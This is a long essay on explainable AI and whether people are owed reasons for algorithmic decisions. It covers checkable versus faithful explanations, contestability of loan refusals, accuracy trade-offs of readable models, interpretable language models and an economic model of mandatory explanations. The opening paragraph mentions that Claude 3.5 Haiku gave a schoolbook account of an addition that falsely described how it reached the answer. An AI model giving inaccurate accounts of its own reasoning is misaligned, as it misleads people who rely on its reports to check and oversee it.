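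A loan officer can look up whether an applicant missed a payment in March, but has no way to check a list of feature weights against the applicant's records. The explanations that helped were ones people could check, and they didn't have to be faithful to be useful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59 was a false description of how it got 95, but anyone could use it to check the sum. For catching errors in a single output, these experiments support asking for reasons people can verify more than asking for a true account of how the system works.

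### Where opaque systems could be used

Buijsman argues that people need to be able to explain the final decision. They can often do so even when they use an opaque system, provided its output isn't itself a proposed decision. Buijsman therefore doesn't conclude that hospitals and companies should give up such systems.

- A system for suspected sepsis doesn't state whether the patient has it. It lists possible diagnoses and suggests tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the system.
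- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system replaced the usual two radiologists. They read the images independently, and a warning from either one led to further examination. This saved work and found more cancers.
- A health insurer's system pays claims automatically if they score high enough. Employees assess the rest without any advice from the system, and approve a sizable share of them.

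These arrangements address several of the problems in the experiments. The radiologist can't rely on an opinion the system hasn't yet given, and a claimant whom the insurer refuses can ask the employee who made the decision to explain it. The automatic approvals are justified only by the system's track record, but claimants rarely contest an approval.

The system still influences the outcome, though. If the sepsis system never suggests the one test that would have revealed the illness, the doctor can fully explain the wrong diagnosis, but that explanation won't show why nobody ordered the test. Buijsman partly acknowledges this by assuming that doctors remain skilled at choosing tests themselves.

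The insurer's approach can also reduce accuracy. A bank that followed it would approve high-scoring applicants automatically and give the others to an employee who couldn't see their scores. Every refusal would then come with a person's reasons. But if the model predicts repayment better than the employee does, the bank would lose that advantage in the cases where a mistake is most likely to hurt an applicant. Someone who cares only about outcomes would want evidence that the employees make up for this loss, for instance by catching errors in the files.

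### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, it is easier than in medicine or lending to separate whether a result is correct from whether people understand it. In October 2026, as *The New York Times* reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to determine whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves up to three variables. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

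In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Fortnow (2026) describes how the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. The result of this check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether the AI had a brilliant insight or failed thousands of times first. Mathematicians have to trust Lean and make sure that the statement it checked is the one they meant, but they don't need an explanation of how the AI found the proof to know that the hypothesis is false.

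When Lean checks an AI's proof, justification is enough to establish that the output is correct. But this is a weak argument for trusting reliable systems, because nobody has to rely on the AI's record. Even if 99 out of 100 of its proofs were wrong, each one Lean accepted would be just as trustworthy. No program can show as conclusively that a loan was rightly refused.

Mathematicians want understanding as well as correct results. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026) accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but argues that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

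A faithful explanation of the AI would not necessarily provide that understanding. A complete record of the computation that produced the proof could contain billions of numbers and still leave a mathematician with no idea why the hypothesis is false. The ideas that make the proof work would help, and people can look for them in the proof itself. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation, even though the result was already certain.

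They also had practical reasons to want to understand it. Many results showing that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and Fortnow explains that those results have now lost that support. Some of those problems may have faster solutions. The Lean certificate can't show which, but researchers who understand how the new method works can try to extend it.

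## Whether people are owed reasons for decisions about them

The argument for relying on good results is about how a system performs on average, but a refused applicant has only one application. Some philosophers think the decider owes that person reasons even if the system makes fewer mistakes than anyone else would. Critics reply that reasons often don't help, and that nobody holds human decision-makers to the same standard.

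### Planning around the rules and correcting mistakes

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, to improve its schools and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had colleagues among those fired, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

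In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to those who make decisions about them and to pursue their goals within the rules. For this, they need a say in what the rules are, enough knowledge of the rules to plan around them, and a way to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. Planning depends on correction because it makes little sense to spend two years qualifying for a job if an undetected clerical error could get the application rejected.

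An interest alone doesn't create a right, because rights impose burdens on other people. Vredenburgh requires that the interest be widespread and under threat, that explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burden. The right holds only against institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid. These can include private firms as well as public agencies.

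The requirement that explanations do better than the alternatives is the hardest to meet, because evidence of a mistake might be enough without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs that he was qualified to do. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the tests were discriminatory. Nobody had explained the rejections, but knowing the test result was enough to start the complaint.

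Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that they were denied a job because of a poor credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be an unreliable one. To object, they first need to know why the employer thought the score was relevant. This is true, but Behm's case shows the value of expert help at least as clearly as the value of an explanation. Vredenburgh accepts that many people will need such help and suggests that experts could provide the explanations for free.

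The explanations Vredenburgh has in mind are quite general. Institutions would state the rules they apply and the main reasons for them. They would also describe what tends to cause the outcome they care about, such as loan repayment, to help people plan. They would not have to trace how they reached each decision.

Knowing the general rule behind a decision can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly across all fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earns 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six. The algorithm would calculate an income of 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and the government might demand repayment of benefits that the picker had correctly claimed while out of work. Any seasonal worker who knew the rule could see what was wrong with it.

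In the best-known defence of a right to explanation, Vredenburgh asks for less explanation than the name suggests. A rule and the reasons for it are largely a justification, and they tell people how the system treats applicants in general, not how it reached one output. Vredenburgh also thinks existing methods can easily produce such rules, even for complex models. They can, but the disagreements between SHAP and LIME are a reason to doubt that the rules they produce are always the ones the model follows.

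### Objections to the right, and other foundations for it

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of decisions about them. They think an explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what matters, depending on the kind demanded. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable choices in science policy. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

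The rarity of unjustified refusals is a weaker objection to a right to reasons than it seems. Nobody knows in advance which refusals are unjustified, so a right limited to those cases would be useless. Courts allow appeals for the same reason, although most verdicts stand. But if explanations rarely change decisions, they need to take little time and money to produce.

According to Huang and Grote, Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024) argues that explanations of algorithms can omit the context of a decision or the factors that made the difference, and proposes assessing a system's effects on society instead. For IMPACT, this might mean checking whether pupils learned more and whether the firings fell unfairly on some group of teachers. A favourable answer would not help a good teacher whom the city fired by mistake. Huang and Grote object that this and similar proposals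 leave out the individual's ability to act.

Other philosophers agree that there is a right but think it needs a more fundamental basis than self-advocacy. Huang and Grote cite Dishaw (2025) and Grant and colleagues (2025) as examples. Grant and colleagues base the right on duties of consideration that deciders owe to the people they decide about. Suppose a bank refuses loan applicants by drawing lots, and one of them would have defaulted. The refusal was correct, and no explanation could have helped that applicant qualify, but they could still complain that the bank never considered their application. Dishaw's view that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision would also rule out the lottery, however good its results.

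In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, and that opaque systems could make this impossible. This supports a duty to explain decisions to the public as well as to the person refused. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge base the right to an explanation on trust. They reject the idea that informed consent is complete once someone has given it, an idea that is especially problematic when companies reuse people's data for new purposes.

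Who should get reasons depends on why reasons are owed. If they are owed so that people can advocate for themselves, a bank owes little to an applicant who could do nothing with the answer. If they are owed because people are due consideration, the applicant has a claim either way, but the bank owes them the consideration itself, and reasons are mainly evidence that it took place.

### Whether people meet the standard themselves

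A right to explanation may also hold machines to a double standard, as Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019. A loan officer may reject an applicant because of their accent, yet sincerely believe the reason was income. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) note that people are notoriously inaccurate when they give reasons after the fact. If society accepts such reasons from people, it seems odd to reject an AI system because nobody can state the real causes of its outputs.

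The law does not always require people to give reasons either. In the United States, a judge who hands down a criminal sentence must explain it, so that the defendant can detect and challenge errors. Nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness, even though its verdict may matter just as much. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two justifications for this. Jurors who had to answer to the public might choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones, and opening their decisions to challenge would weaken confidence in trials and slow the courts. Lawmakers have also dropped some requirements to give reasons. Until 1969, American couples had to prove that one of them had done something wrong before they could divorce, but now every state lets them divorce without giving a specific reason.

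Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society generally expects an explanation when three conditions hold:

- The decision affects someone other than the decider.
- Knowing about an error would be useful, for instance because someone could compensate the victim or decide better next time.
- There is some reason to suspect an error.

These conditions are matters of degree, so a more serious harm can make up for weaker grounds for suspicion. A refused loan clearly meets the first two. The third is harder to meet, because an applicant who sees only the refusal may have no particular grounds for suspicion until they know the reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly allow for this by counting distrust of the decider as grounds, for example when the decider could gain from a decision that harms others.

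"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" concludes that, for now, an AI system should be able to explain itself whenever the law would require a person to do so. Otherwise, organisations could avoid their duties by handing decisions to machines. A legal explanation usually has to show whether and how certain factors affected a decision, and an investigator can often find that out by querying the system.

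Günther and Kasirzadeh reply to the charge by defending a double standard. They argue that some situations, such as automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Doshi-Velez and colleagues' comparison of people and machines gives this view some support. A system can store its inputs and repeat its calculations exactly, and public opinion can't intimidate it, so the usual reason for not making juries explain their verdicts doesn't apply. A flawed lending model may also harm more people than a prejudiced loan officer, because a bank can use it at every branch.

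A machine's decision can be harder to explain afterwards than a person's. A doctor can usually reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis when a patient sues, even without having planned to. But unless a developer designed a system to keep records, the information needed to explain its decision may no longer exist. So even if machines were held to the same duty to explain as people, their developers would have to prepare more to meet it.

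The double-standard argument also bears on why the law values a judge's reasons. If those reasons are an unreliable guide to what went on in the judge's mind, they must serve some other purpose.

### Giving reasons as a court does

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that borrowers need decisions justified in legal and social terms, since nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during the hearing. In Górski's view, methods such as SHAP and LIME mainly serve developers. When researchers showed lawyers texts marked to show which fragments had most influenced an AI system, the lawyers were unsure what to make of them because they were used to working with facts, arguments and evidence.

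Górski thinks a justification should state the facts of the case and the relevant provisions of the law and the contract, and connect them to the decision with a logical argument. A bank might write: "You earn 30,000 euros a year. With this loan, your repayments would take up 45 percent of your income. Our limit is 40 percent, because borrowers above it often fall behind." The applicant could check the income figure, question the limit or argue for an exception. A list of model weights would help them much less. The bank also couldn't give a low score from a credit agency's system as its only reason, just as a court that consults an expert can't rely on the expert's opinion alone.

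But such a letter need not reflect what the model did. Górski gives an example of an attribution in which being 55 years old contributed 40 percent towards a rejection. A letter about repayments could be accurate and never mention age, which the applicant would most want to contest. This is a good reason to keep explanations as well, and despite the paper's title, Górski wants the right to cover both explanations and justifications.

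Górski suggests that language models could turn the output of explanation methods into justifications, supported by logical rules because the models sometimes invent facts. Judging by Arunkumar's experiments with benefit refusals, the justifications would have to depend mostly on the rules.

*The Case Against Explainability* identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law. Officials who must write down their reasons take more care, so they make better decisions. Reasons support due process by giving the person affected something to rebut and a court something to review. Giving reasons also shows respect for the person as someone capable of judging an argument. Finally, reasons make decisions easier to accept, which strengthens the decision-maker's authority.

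The paper argues that explaining a model to the people it affects does little for the first three purposes. A model doesn't become more careful because someone may read its explanation. The usual methods produce something more like a clue for an expert than an explanation for a layperson, and it is doubtful that a machine can acknowledge anyone's humanity. But explanations are very effective at getting people to accept decisions. The paper cites research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it included a justification, even an empty one. An explanation that reassures a rejected applicant without helping them could therefore be worse than none.

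This argument is right that a model can't feel pressure to be careful, but it gives too little weight to the organisations that use models. A bank can feel that pressure, as the Senate report of 1976 assumed. If it had to defend every factor in its model, it might remove the ones it couldn't defend before anyone complained. *The Case Against Explainability* concedes that there may be some effect on designers and deployers, but says it is probably small and needs further study.

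Requiring an employee to write and sign the reasons for a decision could bring back some of the pressure to be careful, since someone who has to stand behind the reasons will probably read the file more closely. This works only if the employee may overrule the model, because otherwise they are just making excuses for a decision they didn't make.

### When an explanation shows only that an error is nearby

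Supporters of explanations often say that explanations help people contest decisions. Unlike someone who seeks recourse, an applicant who contests a refusal doesn't accept that it was correct. Advice to get another internship can help with recourse, but it suggests that the applicant needs to change, which is misleading if the decision was wrong.

Freiesleben, Meding and König, in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what a person would have to show to get a decision overturned. They compare three decisions about the same applicant:

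- The *normatively correct* decision, d\*, approves the applicant if they would in fact repay.
- The *epistemically correct* decision, d(x), approves the applicant if p(x) > τ. Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with characteristics x repays, and τ is the lowest probability the bank is willing to accept.
- The *actual* decision approves the applicant if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the bank has on file.

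A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from d\*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). A bank that lends to someone with a 95 percent chance of repaying has made the epistemically correct decision, but that decision is normatively contestable if the borrower then loses their job and defaults. "Normative" refers here only to the bank's own aims, whether or not those are morally justified. This makes the framework practical, because a bank that stands by its own standards should correct a decision that violates them without waiting for a court to order it.

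Two further levels are weaker. A decision is *somewhere contestable* if the model makes a wrong decision about some applicant with similar characteristics, and a model is *somewhere inaccurate* if it gives a wrong probability for such an applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common types of explanation can establish these weaker claims when the explanations conflict with a sound intuition. They also construct examples in which an explanation reveals a real error but the decision in question is correct.

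Suppose *x* measures financial strength from 0 to 1, the true chance of repayment equals *x*, and a bank wants to lend to anyone with at least an even chance of repaying. The bank's model estimates the chance as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise. The bank therefore approves people with *x* between 0.25 and 0.75, when it should approve everyone with *x* of 0.5 or more.

Suppose an applicant has a 20 percent chance of repaying a loan, but the model estimates 40 percent, and the bank refuses. A counterfactual shows that someone with a 26 percent chance would get an estimate of 52 percent and be approved. The refusal is correct, even though it seems unfair to treat such similar people differently. The model's mistake is in approving the second applicant, who is also unlikely to repay.

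LIME can mislead an applicant in the same way. For an applicant whose financial strength is 0.6, it would show that greater financial strength lowers the model's estimate, which makes no sense. The model is inaccurate here, since it estimates 0.8 instead of 0.6, but it correctly approves this applicant and everyone whose financial strength is within 0.1 of theirs.

*Anchors*, another explanation method, finds conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes. For an applicant at 0.55, it could report that the model approves everyone from just above 0.25 to 0.75. This conflicts with the sound rule that the bank should refuse people below 0.5. The conflict shows that the model would wrongly approve an applicant at 0.49, but approving the applicant at 0.55 is still right.

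Real data can produce equally strange explanations. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a large decision tree on German credit records and found that it refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances. This looks like a fault, and the tree was indeed a poor model, with an accuracy of 68 percent. But the explanations don't show whether the tree should have approved both requests or refused both.

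All this assumes that the intuition is sound, and often it isn't. A lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise similar 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult.

### Evidence that should overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: disagreement between equally good models, errors in the person's file, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

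Disagreement between models matters because developers make many choices that the data don't settle, down to the random numbers that start the training. Suppose a bank repeats its process and ends up with five equally accurate models, including the one it uses. Three refuse an applicant and two approve. If the epistemically correct decision is to approve, three of the five are wrong. If it is to refuse, two are wrong. Either way, at least two fifths of the models misjudge this applicant. The general rule is

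P(model misjudges the applicant) ≥ min(P(model refuses), P(model approves))

and the five models give an estimate of min(3/5, 2/5) = 0.4 for the right-hand side. The rule assumes that the applicant's file is accurate.

This number estimates the least chance that a model drawn from the bank's process would misjudge the applicant. It doesn't mean that the refusal itself has a 40 percent chance of being wrong. Five models are also too few for a precise estimate, and small samples tend to understate disagreement. If the process produced refusals and approvals equally often, the true value would be 0.5, but samples of five would give about 0.31 on average.

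The applicant also needs to know how the models disagree. Their estimates might all be close to the cut-off, which would make the applicant borderline. Or some might be far above it and others far below, which would suggest that the data aren't very informative about similar applicants. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to report the disagreement and to draw the models at random, without regard to the applicant's file, so that it can't pick ones that happen to agree.

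They argue that the bank should take such disagreement seriously unless it has a good reason to prefer the model it used. That seems right, but a three-to-two split supports a careful review more than automatic approval. The bank could fairly answer that most of its models would still refuse, though not that the data settled the matter.

Errors in the file are a more straightforward case. In the earlier loan example, suppose the missed payment and 10,000 euros of the debt belong to someone else with the same name. Correcting both raises the score from 26 to 41, above the cut-off of 40. The bank can't then defend the refusal without questioning its own model. To find such errors, applicants need to see what the bank has on file. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let them test a limited number of alternative inputs to see whether a correction changes the result.

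Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank's system has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would help only if it happened to mention that ratio. It would be much easier to show Aisha the file and ask if it is correct.

A decision can also be wrong because the file, though accurate, leaves out something important. A professor who suspects a student of cheating with AI might change their mind after seeing dated drafts or the document's version history. A detection program can't take these into account if it was never given them. Freiesleben and colleagues, who call such facts *overruling evidence*, prove that if predictions make the best possible use of the available information, adding more information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions.

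The proof doesn't establish how much weight a bank should give a particular fact, such as a signed contract for a better job. The bank's model has no input for that, so the applicant has to explain why the contract makes repayment likely, and the two sides negotiate. Some mistakes can't be corrected with any evidence. An applicant with terrible finances might win the lottery next year and repay everything, but nobody can show this to the bank today.

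Explanations can also help people find evidence that overrules a prediction, a use that the mathematical results don't capture. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. A counterfactual shows that the rating depends on his vegan diet, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong, but without it he might never have thought to mention his diagnosis.

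### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote set a lower bar for contestability than Freiesleben and colleagues. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough information to start a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. By this standard, an error somewhere nearby might be enough, at least if it is glaring. The two groups therefore disagree less than they seem to about what explanations can do.

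They also consider different kinds of wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues concentrate on factual errors and mostly set discrimination aside. A single counterfactual can be powerful in cases of discrimination. A model would have accepted Kenji, the job applicant, if he had been white, so he has grounds to demand a review whether or not he would have been good at the job.

It is hard to get the right counterfactual. Counterfactuals that help people contest a decision usually concern characteristics like race, sex and age, which are useless for recourse because people can't easily change them. An employer has no incentive to volunteer these counterfactuals. Checking each characteristic separately isn't enough, because a model might reject a Black woman who would have been accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three combinations of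 changes to check, and ten give 1,023.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people repeatedly ask the model their own questions. Behm could have asked whether a higher personality score would have got him an interview, then whether a different race would have. The employer could no longer choose which true counterfactuals to reveal, and applicants could draw on facts about themselves that nobody else knows.

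The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. People would then need to choose their questions carefully, and they may not know which to ask. A patient with unexplained headaches knows their own habits but needs a doctor to ask about the relevant ones. Behm knew about his diagnosis but might not have realised that it could affect a personality test.

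For this reason, Huang and Grote take up Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers, who would know the law, the statistics and the model's past mistakes. These case workers could help people choose their questions and use the answers. Case workers would cost far more than an automatic list of reasons, and Huang and Grote leave open how much of that cost a right to explanation could justify.

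## Whether a duty to explain slows progress

Opponents of a right to explanation worry that it would slow progress in AI, for three reasons. Explainable systems may be less accurate than opaque ones, complying with a duty to explain takes time and money, and developers may abandon promising methods whose results they can't explain.

Each claim needs different evidence. Researchers can test the claim about accuracy by training readable and opaque models on the same data and comparing them. Testing the claim about cost requires data on what companies spend. The claim about abandoned methods is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe a system that a company decided not to build. The best evidence would come from comparing similar developers, some with a duty to explain and some without.

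### The case against the duty

Wallace (2017), in *EU's Right to Explanation*, called the right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) a "harmful restriction" more than a year before it took effect. Wallace, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that explanations are often unnecessary and sometimes infeasible. A driverless car can log what its many algorithms do, but highly paid data scientists would need hours to make the log intelligible. Wallace also described a program that uses the pen strokes in a handwritten name to predict whether the name is male or female, but whose developers don't know why it works.

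That example conflates two kinds of explanation. The developers might be able to report which strokes the program relies on without knowing why those strokes go with male or female names. A duty to explain how a system reached its output requires only that they report the strokes. Wallace's objection is stronger against Vredenburgh, who also wants institutions to describe what tends to cause the outcome they predict.

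Wallace would instead have regulators monitor results over time for evidence of bias. Wallace thinks the law shouldn't demand explanations in areas where opaque algorithms consistently make better decisions. The same rules should apply to people and machines. Wallace and Castro (2018), in *The Impact of the EU’s New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, add that a company could escape a duty that covers only algorithms by going back to human decision-makers, who are often less accurate and more biased. Doshi-Velez and colleagues feared the opposite, that organisations would escape their duties by handing decisions to machines. A duty that applied equally to people and machines would remove both incentives.

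David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in 2018 that governments should regulate what AI systems are meant to achieve rather than how they work. According to Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*, Weinberger thinks machine learning is useful because its models can take account of more than people can follow, so simplifying a model until people understand it would remove that advantage. He argues that society should decide what it wants from a system and what it will give up to get it. People can debate how a driverless car should balance speed against safety, for example, without knowing anything about neural networks.

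Weinberger accepts that this leaves some harms unexplained. RTInsights' *Cracking Open AI's "Black Box" Versus Keeping the Lid Shut* reports Weinberger's example of a driverless car that veers off course and kills its occupant, where people would want an explanation but there would be none.

The health-costs algorithm supports Weinberger's approach, since the problem was what it was built to predict. The pneumonia models are evidence against that approach, because predicting which patients will die was a sensible goal, and a debate about goals would probably not have uncovered the asthma pattern.

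### Whether readable models are less accurate

Wallace and Castro say there is an inherent trade-off between accuracy and transparency. The more variables a model uses, and the more complex the links between them, the harder it is for a person to work out how it reached a decision. They conclude that a strict duty to explain would push companies towards simpler, less accurate models, which would make decisions less fair.

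In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called this trade-off a "myth" with no real data to support it. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) summarises her argument that when the data are meaningful features in a table, as in a loan file, complex methods such as neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Her claim does not cover images, sound or free text.

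A comparison from September 2026 supports Rudin's view. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 Americans in a health survey had ever had a heart attack. One was a readable model that adds up curves, like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.8430, and the best of the others, a large opaque model called TabICL, reached 0.8440. Given 10,000 pairs of people, one who had had a heart attack and one who hadn't, TabICL would rank about ten more pairs correctly than the readable model. It also took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the readable model took a tenth of a second.

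The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. The survey recorded whether people had already been diagnosed with heart disease or had a chest scan, both of which often follow a heart attack. Removing these two inputs lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, fifty times the gap between the readable model and TabICL.

Older comparisons are less consistent:

| Comparison | AUC of readable models | AUC of opaque model |
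|---|---|---|
| Past heart attacks, 2026 | 0.843 (curves), 0.841 (logistic regression) | 0.844 (TabICL) |
| Deaths from pneumonia, 2015 | 0.857 (curves) | 0.846 (random forest) |
| Deaths from pneumonia, mid-1990s | 0.77 (logistic regression) | 0.86 (neural network) |

In the 1990s, a hospital that insisted on logistic regression would have given up a lot of accuracy. Twenty years later, an improved readable method outperformed an opaque one on data about the same disease. So the size of the trade-off depends on the data and on how good the readable methods are at the time. Three medical comparisons can't establish that the trade-off has disappeared for all tabular data.

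Some evidence points the other way. *TabTune* (2025) reports that opaque models pre-trained on many tables, of the same type as TabICL, are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, averaging about 85 to 88 percent against 83 to 86 percent. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, that could mean 2,000 to 4,000 more correct predictions. Boosted trees are also opaque, so this doesn't compare opaque models with readable ones. But if readable models only match boosted trees, as they did in the heart survey, they would trail the pre-trained models by about as much. In the heart survey, though, the pre-trained models had no such lead, and one of the two did slightly worse than the readable model.

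A duty to explain also need not require a readable model. A bank could keep its opaque model and explain refusals with SHAP or counterfactuals, which would leave its accuracy unchanged. But the explanations would have the problems of those methods, such as reasons that change with the baseline. How much accuracy the bank has to give up therefore depends on how faithful the law requires its explanations to be.

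Wallace and Castro recognise that much depends on how strict the duty is. The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, which could mean a general description of the system or a precise account of each decision. Their objection about accuracy applies to the precise account. They would accept a duty that companies could meet with a basic description of how an algorithm works and what data it uses.

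### What readable language models cost

The trade-off is much clearer for language models, although its size depends on what developers want people to be able to read.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the computation itself readable. At OpenAI, they trained small models on Python code and forced most of the parameters to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each part of these models connects to only a few others, so people can trace how the model does a task. On 20 simple coding tasks, the part of the model that performed each task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability.

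One task was to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that the model did this in three steps:

1. It detects each opening bracket.
2. It averages these detections over all the text so far.
3. If the average is high enough, it writes two closing brackets.

From this they predicted that a long list would make the model leave out the second closing bracket, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten pieces of text but only 0.02 over 100. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Here researchers used an explanation to learn something new about models they couldn't read.

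Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. At that rate, the sparse equivalent of a model that cost $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced ones. It also took a researcher about a day to understand how a model did each task. Later work suggests that people can read these models in even finer detail. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining parameters make sense one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

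Guide Labs found a much less demanding approach. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. An added layer just before the output expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, plus an unlabelled remainder. The labels come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Users can see which concepts contributed to an output, and can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output.

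This layer accounts for only 4 percent of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, but those models used 2 to 16 times more computing power in training, so the gap doesn't show how much readability reduces performance. A better test is a series of smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance by a small amount that didn't grow with scale.

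These are a developer's results for its own product, and Steerling-8B is small by current standards. It is also less readable than a sparse model, because the layers that identify the relevant concepts are still an ordinary neural network. If it rejected a loan application partly because of a concept such as "financial distress", a loan officer could see that concept and the words that influenced it, but could not follow the calculation connecting them. This might be enough for a refusal letter, but probably not for an investigator who suspects that the decision had a hidden cause.

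### What compliance costs

Wallace and Castro's main argument about cost is that human review, which the GDPR requires for some automated decisions, takes more time and expertise as models become more complex. They call the requirement "essentially a tax" on systems that do calculations people could not practically do themselves. Human review is a separate duty from explaining the decision, but a reviewer who has to understand the model must do much of the same work.

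They don't estimate the cost of either duty. They mention a fine of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is greater, but that is the maximum penalty for breaking the law, not the cost of obeying it. Mohammadi and colleagues set the cost of explanations at zero because SHAP and LIME are free to download. That is too low, since a bank still has to choose a baseline, check the explanations and answer questions about them.

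How much a bank spends on explaining refusals would depend mostly on whether employees are involved. Once a program can list the main reasons for a refusal, each additional list costs almost nothing. But if the bank refuses 10,000 applicants a year and an employee spends half an hour with each, the explanations take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs.

Some of the work that Wallace expected data scientists to do has since become cheap. Karvonen and colleagues' system investigates an odd response from a language model for one or two dollars. That price is what researchers paid to run an experiment. It excludes the lawyers, record-keeping and customer service that a legal duty would require, so it doesn't show what a duty to explain costs the companies that have one.

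### An economic model of mandatory explanations

Mohammadi and colleagues find that a law requiring full explanations could leave both companies and customers worse off, even without the drawbacks that critics usually mention. In their economic model, explanations are free, don't reduce accuracy and don't reveal secrets.

The model has two firms selling a product that relies on AI, such as a loan. Every customer buys from one of them. Customers differ in how much they care about quality and in what kind of explanation suits them, and the firms may use different methods, such as SHAP and LIME. What a customer gains from a firm is

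u = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

Here V is the basic value of the product, q is its quality, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The variable d is the distance between the explanation the customer would like and the one the firm offers, t is how much customers mind that distance, and ξ is the share of the decision that the firm explains, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The firms first decide whether to offer explanations, then choose the quality of their products, which costs them βq², and finally set their prices.

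Mismatched explanations allow the firms to charge more, because a customer will pay extra to stay with the firm whose explanations suit them. As both firms explain more, the last term in the formula shrinks, and at ξ = 1 it disappears. The customer then has no reason to prefer either firm's explanations, so the firms have to compete on price.

If the firms' methods are as different as possible and their quality is equal, the price is t(1 − ξ). If t is 100 euros, each firm charges 100 euros if it explains nothing, 20 euros if it explains 80 percent of a decision, and nothing if it explains everything. At a price of zero, the firms can't recover the money they have already spent on quality, so both leave the market and customers can't buy the product.

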